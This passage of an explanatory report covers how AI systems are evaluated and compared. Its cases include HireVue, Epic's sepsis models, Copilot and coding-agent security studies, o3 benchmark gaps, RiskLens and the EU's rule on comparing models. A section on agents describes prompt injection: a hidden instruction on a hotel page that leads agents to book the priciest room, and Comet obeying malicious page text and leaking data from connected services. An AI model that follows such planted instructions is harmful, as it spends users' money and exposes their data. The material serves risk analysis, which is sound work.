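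EPIC also accused HireVue of deception, a charge that depended on how one sentence was read. HireVue told applicants that it didn't use facial recognition technology or track their features "for identity recognition purposes", according to EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). EPIC relied on an FTC definition of facial recognition that includes software for reading expressions. But HireVue may have meant only that it didn't use faces to identify people. EPIC's summary leaves out the words about identity, which makes the contradiction look clearer than it was.

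EPIC's complaint probably overstated how many employers used HireVue's scoring software. EPIC wrote that HireVue assessed applicants for more than 700 employers. In January 2021 HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that only about 20 per cent of customers used the predictive feature, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The others had people review the videos. Twenty per cent of 700 customers would be about 140 employers. A company's customer count is therefore an upper limit on how many use any one feature.

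HireVue announced that month that it had stopped using visual analysis in new assessments. HireVue (2021) said it had made the change "independently" in early 2020, because software had become so good at analysing language that faces added little. Parker also said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the visual component "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". Public criticism therefore seems to have contributed to the decision, but EPIC was only one of the critics. Three US senators had also asked regulators about facial analysis in hiring, and Illinois had passed a law requiring applicants' consent to AI analysis of their video interviews.

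Parker told Fortune that nonverbal features contributed just 4 per cent to the model's predictive accuracy, even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. This and the earlier figure of 10 to 30 per cent of the score could both be true. If applicants who smile more also tend to use friendlier words, the software can give smiles a lot of weight but predict almost as well without them. The earlier figure helped show how much an applicant's face could affect the result, even though the employer, as the later figure showed, gained little from it.

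In *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*, applicants suing under an Illinois law on biometric data cited HireVue's marketing white paper on its "thousands of data points" as evidence that the company had collected information about their faces.

When HireVue made its announcement about visual analysis, it also released an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing. The press release quoted the auditors' conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But HireVue's Zuloaga (2021) acknowledged in *Industry leadership* that the auditors had examined one ready-made assessment for people starting their careers. In an essay reposted by Low (2021), a critic who had seen the audit objected that it didn't cover the facial analysis that had caused the controversy. A hospital using a custom HireVue test to hire experienced nurses couldn't have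 learned from this audit whether its test was fair.

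## What do independent evaluations add?

Independent evaluations can supply a system's failure rate, the number developers most often leave out. They also let outsiders check advertised scores. But each evaluation covers one version of a system on one group of people or tasks, so a good result may not hold after an update or in a different hospital. Many products, including most AI agents, have no public independent evaluation.

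A replication study and a use-case evaluation can produce different results for the same system. Suppose a developer reports that its software finds 90 per cent of broken wrists in X-rays. Researchers who test it on a similar set of X-rays and get 89 per cent have replicated the result. If a children's hospital then carries out a use-case evaluation on its own patients and gets 70 per cent, the developer's figure may still be right for adults, but the hospital has learned that the software would miss three in ten of its patients' wrist fractures.

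### Epic's prediction tools

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to many US hospitals and offers them models that predict what will happen to a patient. The best known predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, then offers them to all its customers.

Epic reports the accuracy of these models as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 puts about 65 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, while a perfect model gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. The AUROC doesn't show how many alerts are false, because that also depends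 on how common sepsis is and on the threshold, the score at which the hospital decides to raise an alert.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (March 2026), Patel, Crusco and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They took Epic's own figures from documents that only people with institutional access can read, so most outsiders can learn what Epic claims only from a study like this.

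| Epic's model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outsiders' pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | Unplanned intensive care or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Readmission model | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | Death in the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
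| No-show model | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

Epic's claims were about right for the deterioration index but too high for the end-of-life index and the first sepsis model. Its model of deaths in intensive care scored 0.89 in the one outside study of it, close to the claimed 0.90. An analyst therefore can't correct for a vendor's optimism by subtracting the same amount from every figure. Someone who had seen only the end-of-life results might subtract 0.13 from all of Epic's figures, which would put the deterioration index at 0.67. A hospital might then reject a tool that works about as well as Epic claimed.

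Part of the end-of-life gap probably comes from who was in the studies. Two of the three covered only cancer patients and found 0.71 and 0.73. When most patients are seriously ill, it is harder to pick out those who will die soonest. The third study covered people aged 65 or older and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's 0.89.

Two separate studies at the University of Michigan also found poor results for the first sepsis model, 0.62 and 0.63. In a third study, of nine hospitals, results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. A hospital that reads only the pooled figure of 0.65 can't tell where in that range its own result would fall. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run such a model without showing staff its scores, and compare the scores with what happens to the patients. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results,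 in which case the true averages are lower than the pooled ones.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) is a use-case evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model at two county emergency departments in Houston, Texas. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and the researchers thought they probably differed a lot from the patients in Epic's training data. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits during 2023, and in 550 of these (7.6 per cent) the patient developed sepsis within the next six hours. The reported share of sepsis cases that the alert caught in this window is 14.7 per cent, but this excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time. Including them lowers the share to about 10 per cent.

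The Houston study also measured whether the warnings came early enough to help, which an AUROC can't show. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. This time Epic's claim, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right at the first two sites and too low at the other two. The researchers got Epic's figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February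 2025, so no outsider could have looked them up.

The new version performed better than the old one at all four sites, so the first model's bad results are no longer good evidence about a hospital that has switched. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version and that more than 100 still used the original. A journalist writing about sepsis alerts at a local hospital should ask which version it runs before citing any of these studies.

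Even a fairly high AUROC can come with a lot of false alarms. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it scored (its sensitivity). At Michigan the model then correctly left alone 83 per cent of patients without sepsis (its specificity), and 4.1 per cent of patients had sepsis (the prevalence). For 10,000 patients, that works out as follows:

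| | Model flags the patient | Model doesn't flag the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | 246 | 164 | 410 |
| Patient doesn't develop sepsis | 1,630 | 7,960 | 9,590 |
| Total | 1,876 | 8,124 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 flagged patients, or about 13 per cent, have sepsis. The general formula is:

share of flagged patients who are ill = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

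With the Michigan numbers, this is 0.0246 ÷ (0.0246 + 0.1630), or about 0.13 again. False alarms outnumber true ones because far more patients don't have sepsis than do. This is also why the site with the best AUROC didn't have the most reliable alerts. At MetroHealth, 1.8 per cent of all patients and 20 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon had a lower AUROC, but 6.4 per cent of all patients and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis there.

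The 60 per cent sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30.1 per cent of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour with no blood count available, and the study excluded them. If the model catches 60 per cent of the remaining 69.9 per cent, it catches about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases at the hospital.

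The study also couldn't count patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, because it defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. These are the patients a warning system would help most. The same definition may have made the model look more accurate, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new model arrived.

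### An alarm-fatigue scenario

The Michigan figures are enough to start a scenario about alarm fatigue, in which staff get so many false alarms that they begin to ignore true ones. The study covered 32,642 visits there over four months. At the threshold used for the comparison, the model would have flagged about 50 patients a day, about seven of whom had sepsis.

In one scenario, a nurse goes to the bedside for every alert in her first week. Seven in eight of the patients don't have sepsis, and by the second month she closes most alerts without getting up. One night she closes an alert for a man recovering from surgery whose blood pressure has begun to fall. A doctor notices the sepsis on the morning round, and the man dies because he got antibiotics six hours late.

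Counting each patient once understates the problem a nurse would face, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alarms for the same person. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff at Michigan would have to deal with about 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined this difference at three hospitals around Boston. They used Epic's standard version of the new model, whereas the four health systems in the other study had all tuned it to their own patients first. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one, but when they judged its predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of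 false alerts per true one rose to 24.

They argue that the first method is biased in the model's favour. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before the illness began and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alarms. However, the size of the drop depends on how researchers do the hourly calculation. Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions, using a different method and tuned models, and found 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window.

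Muting the alert for eight hours after it goes off would spare the nurse a lot of interruptions, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and muting the alert at that point can suppress a later, correct one. In the scenario, the man's alert might never have appeared on the nurse's screen.

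These studies support the first half of the scenario much better than the second. They measured false alarms, but none recorded how often nurses dismissed an alert or whether anyone died as a result. The Houston results suggest a less deadly version. Doctors there were often treating sepsis before the alert appeared, so ignoring it would have made little difference to those patients, and the main harm would have been wasted time. A hospital can find out which version is closer to the truth by recording how often staff dismiss alerts and how long patients with a dismissed alert wait for antibiotics.

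### GitHub Copilot, tested twice

Studies of GitHub Copilot show that two versions of a product are hard to compare even when researchers repeat a test. In August 2021, while Copilot was still a preview, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished pieces of code to complete for *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They checked the 1,689 resulting programs for known security weaknesses and found about 40 per cent vulnerable.

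The 40 per cent figure covers only tasks where security was at stake, not everything Copilot wrote. Pearce and colleagues designed each task so that a careless answer could contain a particular weakness. To estimate how much insecure code a company would end up with, an analyst would also need to know how often its programmers faced such tasks and how many bad suggestions they accepted.

Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated 29 of the tasks in the programming language Python. In the original study, 209 of the 572 programs for these tasks were vulnerable, or 36.5 per cent. In the replication it was 112 of 411, or 27.3 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 25.06 per cent, which comes from dividing the same 112 by 447, a total that doesn't match the paper's own results table.)

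The average also depends on how many programs Copilot happened to produce for each task. If all 29 tasks count equally, the vulnerable share fell from about 40 to 21 per cent, so the improvement was larger than the headline suggests. But it was very uneven:

| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 13 of 66 | 0 of 47 |
| Database queries that an attacker can alter | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
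| Loading data from strangers in a way that can run their code | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

In February 2023, GitHub added a filter for weaknesses including passwords written into code and unsafe database queries, which may explain some of the improvement. But Majdinasab and colleagues also had to use a newer version of the program that scans for weaknesses, and they think this explains part of the change in the password results. In one task about storing passwords, the vulnerable share fell from 18 of 20 programs to 0 of 10, but most of the new programs contained errors, and the researchers counted those as not vulnerable. A programmer would have to fix the errors and could add the weakness while doing so.

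A company that used Copilot to write code for loading customers' files should not have been reassured by the lower average, because Copilot had become twice as likely to make the relevant mistake. For a scenario, the result for the specific weakness is more useful than the overall percentage.

### Coding agents in 2026

Both Copilot studies are now dated because programmers increasingly give whole tasks to coding agents, which read a company's existing code, write new code and test it themselves. Two recent studies show that these agents are much better at writing code that works than at writing code that is secure.

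*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack for only 25.1 per cent.

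The two percentages can't show whether AI-written code has become less secure since 2021, because they measure different things. The 2021 tasks were a few lines long, and a program could count as safe even if it didn't work. Some of the 2026 tasks required rebuilding thousands of lines, and the researchers had deliberately picked many of the hardest vulnerabilities.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking for secure code. The best result among the four agents they retested rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent. But the reminder hardly helped with one kind of mistake, code that reveals information it should keep private. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent for a page where customers can look up their orders, without mentioning that customers mustn't see each other's orders, because that seems obvious. The page could work when the owner tries it, yet let a stranger read every customer's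 home address by changing a number in the link.

Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested. The researchers also used Qwen to help write the tests, so the study is not an independent evaluation of that model. Qwen ranked in the middle of the six, which is some reassurance that the tests didn't favour it.

A company's own code can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) gave five agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tasks in real software projects. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the security test 91 per cent of the time when that code was secure and 42 per cent when it wasn't. Across the five agents,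 the average drop was 35 percentage points.

The agents were copying the bad examples. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the weakness about 70 per cent of the time. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

A bank with 20-year-old software and a start-up with none could therefore get very different results from the same agent. The bank could not predict its results from any published score, so it would have to run a use-case evaluation on its own code. The study also suggests a simple mitigation, having an agent review new code separately before anyone uses it. This review would still miss some weaknesses, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agents could fix the ones they found.

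### Retesting OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released model the following April and found that it solved about 10 per cent. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise such scores.

There were at least three innocent explanations for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3. OpenAI may have let the model work for longer or given it better tools. Epoch AI had also used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an older set of 180. Finally, the model had changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had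 also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, although the higher one got the attention.

A different test shows most clearly how much the change of model mattered. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of visual puzzles for AI, tested the December version, which nobody could buy, and confirmed scores of 76 and 88 per cent, depending on how much computing power the model could use. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41 and 53 per cent. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and that customers would get less computing power than was used in the December test.

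A risk scenario may need the developer's score rather than an outside evaluator's, depending on who is using the model. OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved 32 per cent of FrontierMath when it could run Python code. According to the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's own set-up got 11 per cent from the same model. The lower figure may be the better guide to what an ordinary customer will get, but the higher one is safer to assume for a skilled attacker, who can build better tools too.

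On some tests, developers' scores match those of independent testers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. As with Epic, an analyst has to check each claim individually.

Epoch AI isn't fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and has the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access could have given OpenAI's models an advantage, and the funding gave Epoch AI a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, but Epoch AI still published the lower score. In June 2026 it released a new version of the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so neither of the 2025 figures is very precise.

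### What gets in the way of outside testing

Testers often can't tell why their result differs from the developer's, because the developer hasn't published the prompts, settings or code behind its score. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it claimed 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI averaged 55 per cent over 16 attempts. Epoch AI suspected that different settings explained the gap but couldn't confirm this. It also found that changing only the software that gives a model its tools and instructions moved GPT-5's score on a programming test by up to 11 percentage points.

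Silent updates make it impossible to repeat some tests exactly. Pearce and colleagues could find no version number for the Copilot they tested, and its default settings were secret. Majdinasab and colleagues therefore couldn't test the same version again, and could only compare a newer Copilot with an unidentified older one. Anyone who tests a product should at least record the date and settings, and the version if there is one.

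Advertised scores can also change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the draft it sent to journalists listed a score of 98.6 per cent on one reasoning test, while the public page listed 99.99 per cent. On the same page, a score for an Anthropic model went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83 per cent within about a day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it was normal to make adjustments between the draft and the final version. Analysts who cite a launch page should save a dated copy, because a reader who checks the page the next day may find a different number.

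Some researchers also risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how companies' terms of service discourage testing, and how it is unclear which tests the companies allow. After an artist showed that Midjourney would produce images very close to copyrighted ones, Midjourney added penalties to its terms, warning anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause could deter people who pirate films, but it could also deter a researcher who needs to produce an infringing image to prove that the product can.

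The paper proposes a legal safe harbour, a commitment by companies not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. Some companies already protect researchers who look for security flaws, but the paper criticises this protection for not extending to other research. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may therefore risk legal action, even where someone who finds a way to steal users' passwords may be protected.

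A company would need some way to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers, for instance by requiring them to report what they find and not to harm real users. A promise not to sue also wouldn't stop the company from closing a researcher's account, which may be enough to end a study. The promise wouldn't help with products that outsiders can't access, either. To test Epic's sepsis model, a researcher needs a hospital that runs it and will share its patients' records. A patients' group that suspects the alerts are failing therefore still has to persuade the hospital to investigate.

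## When does evidence about one system apply to another?

A failure in one AI system is evidence about another if the two share the cause and nothing in the second system prevents the failure. Analysts often have to reason this way when nobody has tested the product they are assessing. When this reasoning goes wrong, it is usually because the two products look very similar but don't share the cause.

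### The argument and its weak point

The argument has four premises:

1. System A failed in a particular way.
2. A certain feature of A caused the failure.
3. System B has the same feature.
4. Nothing known about B would stop that feature from causing the same failure.

If all four are true, B may fail in the same way.

The second premise is usually the hardest to establish. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a nurse a drug dose that is ten times too high, and a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot on the same language model to answer customers' questions about medicines. If the model made up the dose, the pharmacy's chatbot may well do the same. But the hospital's chatbot may have correctly copied the dose from a drug database that contained a misprint. In that case, the pharmacy needs to find out which database its own chatbot uses, and the choice of model hardly matters. Even software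 without AI that prints labels for medicine bottles could be just as dangerous if it uses the faulty database.

One way to check a suspected cause is to look for a system that has the same feature but didn't fail. Epic trained its first sepsis model on data from a few hospitals, which could explain its poor results elsewhere. But Epic trained its deterioration index the same way, and outside tests roughly confirmed the company's claims for it. Training on a few hospitals may have contributed to the sepsis model's problems, but it can't be the whole explanation.

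A comparison between two systems is much stronger when the analyst understands the cause well enough to predict how a difference between them would change the result. Credo AI could treat a Meta model's energy use as a lower bound for Codex because it knew the difference in hardware would make Codex's figure higher.

The conclusion is only that B *may* fail, not that it will fail as often as A. Even the same product can perform very differently in different places, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

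Arguing that B is safe because A is takes more evidence than warning that B could fail as A did. One shared cause is enough to justify the warning, whereas the argument for safety holds only if no difference between the systems matters. If the hospital's chatbot had answered nurses' questions for a year without a mistake, the pharmacy still couldn't conclude that its customers would be safe. Customers may ask about drugs that the hospital never uses, and they are less likely than nurses to notice an absurd dose.

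### What two systems can have in common

Two systems can share a base model (the trained model inside the product), a design, a task or a group of users. Each similarity supports a different part of a risk scenario:

| What they share | What probably carries over | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weaknesses of the model, such as inventing facts or obeying hidden instructions | How much damage the weakness can do |
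| Design | Faults in how the system uses data, such as learning from records that its own predictions influence | How strong the effect is with other data |
| Task | The kind of mistake that would hurt someone, such as missing a case of sepsis | How often the system makes that mistake |
| Users | How people respond, for instance by ignoring an alarm that is usually false | How often the system puts them in that situation |

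PredPol shows why a system's design can matter more than its subject. A shop could use software that sends security guards to the aisles with the most recorded thefts. If the guards record most of the thefts themselves, the software could develop the same feedback loop as a predictive policing program that relies on drug arrests. A policing program that used only victims' reports would be closer in subject but less likely to have the loop.

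### Agents that run on the same models

A shared base model is the most common link between AI agents. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their 2025 survey relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers that used their own models. Evaluators can therefore learn something about many products by testing a handful of models. But an update that makes one of these models less safe could also make many products less safe at once.

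The analyst has to find out which model a product uses. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose between models from different companies, so two firms with the same agent may be exposed to different weaknesses. Knowing only the model's family isn't enough, because a test of one GPT model may not apply to the next.

Two agents that use the same model can pose different risks if their tools, permissions or safeguards differ. ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze agents both use OpenAI models, but they have access to different things. The table compares them with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, based on Staufer and colleagues' descriptions of all three at the end of 2025.

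| Agent | What it mainly acts on | When a person must approve an action | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Websites | Before sensitive steps, such as paying | Runs on a separate virtual computer with limited network access |
| HubSpot Breeze | A company's own databases and tools | By default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval | Limited mainly by the tools and user roles the company allows |
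| Perplexity Comet | Websites and connected services | Proceeds by itself once the user has given it a task | None documented beyond defences against hidden instructions |

Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to book the most expensive room, and the models inside ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze are equally likely to follow it. ChatGPT Agent should give the user a chance to notice the price before paying. Comet might complete the booking. Breeze would be unlikely to visit the page, but a similar instruction in a customer's record could make it alter other records. An analyst can apply evidence of the model's weakness from one agent to another, but has to work out separately how that weakness could lead to harm in each.

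In 2025, security researchers found that the browser agent Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, and that some web addresses could make it give away data from connected services. Staufer and colleagues note similar vulnerabilities in Opera Neon, another browser agent. Both products read pages written by strangers and can act for the user. A new browser agent with that design deserves the same scrutiny, whichever model it runs on.

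### Incident databases as evidence

Public incident databases are a good place to look for failures that might also occur in the system being assessed. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses. AIAAIC, a similar collection, also includes controversies. An entry can show that a failure is possible, which is often enough to justify a scenario. It can't show how common the failure is, because the databases include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and they rarely record how often the system worked properly.

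The number of entries is also a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) collected 346 incidents from AIAAIC for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months. Over the same periods, the number of new AI products it collected fell from 9,688 to 755. Companies didn't stop launching AI products, so that fall must reflect how the data was gathered. The rise in incidents may partly reflect this too.

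An incident entry is most useful when it includes the cause. When Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential, Microsoft blamed a code error. If that is right, there is no particular reason to expect the same fault in other assistants that run on the same model. Without Microsoft's explanation, an analyst might have blamed the model and warned buyers of other products that use it.

### How RiskLens matches incidents to products

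RiskLens is a tool that searches past incidents for those that could be relevant to a new product. Its data consist of 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the description of each product and incident and fills in eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. The tool then scores every incident against the new product and shows the five incidents with the highest scores. It also drafts scenarios and suggests mitigations.

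The score depends on which features match and how similar the two descriptions are:

score = σ(weights of the matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + b)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The constant b shifts all the scores up or down. A feature adds its full weight if it matches exactly and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses the tool to assess its new chatbot, and the database contains two incidents. In one, the hospital's chatbot gave a nurse the wrong dose. In the other, a clinic's label printer printed the wrong dose because of a misprint in a drug database that the pharmacy's chatbot also uses. The weights below are real, but the matches, the text similarities (0.6 and 0.5) and the value of b are invented.

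| Part of the score | Weight | Hospital chatbot | Label printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | 1.178 | 0 |
| Application domain | 1.058 | 1.058 | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | 0 | 0 |
| Output type | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Target users | 0.650 | 0 | 0 |
| Model class | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0 |
| Form of interaction | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0 |
| Text similarity | 0.503 | 0.302 | 0.252 |
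| Constant b | | −3 | −3 |
| Total | | 1.421 | −1.690 |
| **Score** | | **0.81** | **0.16** |

The label printer's incident gets a much lower score, although it is the only incident whose cause the pharmacy's chatbot definitely shares. None of the eight features covers where a system gets its facts. The hospital's incident would score about 0.81 whether the model had invented the dose or copied it from a database that the pharmacy doesn't use.

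Tang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is only a starting point, and that an incident from a different field may be more useful than one involving similar technology. For Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. The products differ, but both hold private information that a stranger might see.

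### What the RiskLens win rates measure

The researchers set the weights by training the formula to reproduce ratings from GPT-4o. They had it rate 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including contextual relevance and exploitability, and averaged the results. One of the six qualities was whether the application domain matched, which helps explain why that feature has the second-highest weight.

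To test the tool, the researchers compared its recommendations with those of a simpler method that ranks incidents only by how similar their descriptions are to the product's. They had GPT-4o pick the more relevant incident in each pair, without telling it which method had chosen which incident.

| Test | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, 50 products left out of the training data | 246 | 212 (86.2%) |
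| The same formula, with products from the following 20 months | 150 | 128 (85.3%) |
| 21 features, retrained, with new judging criteria | 245 | 224 (91.4%) |

The formula kept nearly all of its advantage on the later products without retraining, which is encouraging because the market had changed a lot. Autonomous agents made up 1 per cent of the earlier products and 18 per cent of the later ones.

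However, GPT-4o extracted the features, supplied the training ratings and judged the results. A formula trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings has an advantage when GPT-4o is also the judge. The researchers checked 50 comparisons themselves. One judged which incident was more relevant and another verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's 86 per cent of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o's judgments were reasonable, but both people had helped build the tool.

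All three win rates therefore measure how relevant the recommended incidents were judged to be. None of the tests checked whether a product later caused the kind of harm that the recommended incident suggests, so even a tool that won every comparison might not predict harm.

The additional features came from a study of 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers who had used AI. Each chose or invented a product, diagrammed a plan for assessing its risks, used RiskLens, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and confidence. One participant said their first judgment was "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident reports let them justify a rating. But only the participants rated the plans, and there was no control group, so an hour of reading news stories about AI might also have improved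 them.

Participants wanted the tool to consider things such as vulnerable groups, local laws and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the formula. They also changed the criteria GPT-4o used as a judge, so the rise from 86.2 to 91.4 per cent doesn't show how much the new features helped.

Of the new features, the failure mechanism is the closest to a cause, but its weight is 0.356, less than half that of the application domain (0.823). Even the improved score therefore depends more on a shared field than on a shared way of failing. Tang and colleagues also point out that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't establish that it would interrupt a particular failure. RiskLens can help an analyst find incidents to consider, but the analyst still has to find out why each one happened.

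### The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets developers of the most advanced AI models avoid repeating safety checks when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must make this comparison separately for each severe risk, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks.

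The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

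The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario for it.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from tiny differences that don't materially increase the risk. (A lower score is safer here, because these capabilities could help someone cause harm.)
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

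The visibility condition would exclude most comparisons made from public documents. The code assumes that developers have enough visibility into their own models, but it assumes this about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for the full assessment, including the model's parameters. A company that had read only a rival model's system card would struggle to meet this standard. The developer must also allow a wider safety margin where information about the reference model is missing.

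These conditions are strict because the comparison replaces evidence about the new model. A developer that meets them doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers, adds that such a model can be exempt from six-monthly full reassessments. The developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office, but an outsider may see neither the justification nor any new tests.

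A weakness of the rule is that a model on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has put it through the full assessment. The developer still has to consider any reasons to doubt the model's safety, but there may be none on record if nobody has looked for problems. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped.

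### Medical devices approved by comparison

The US has much longer experience of approving products by comparing them with existing ones. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company can get permission to sell a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the older device the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market the same way, so devices form chains.

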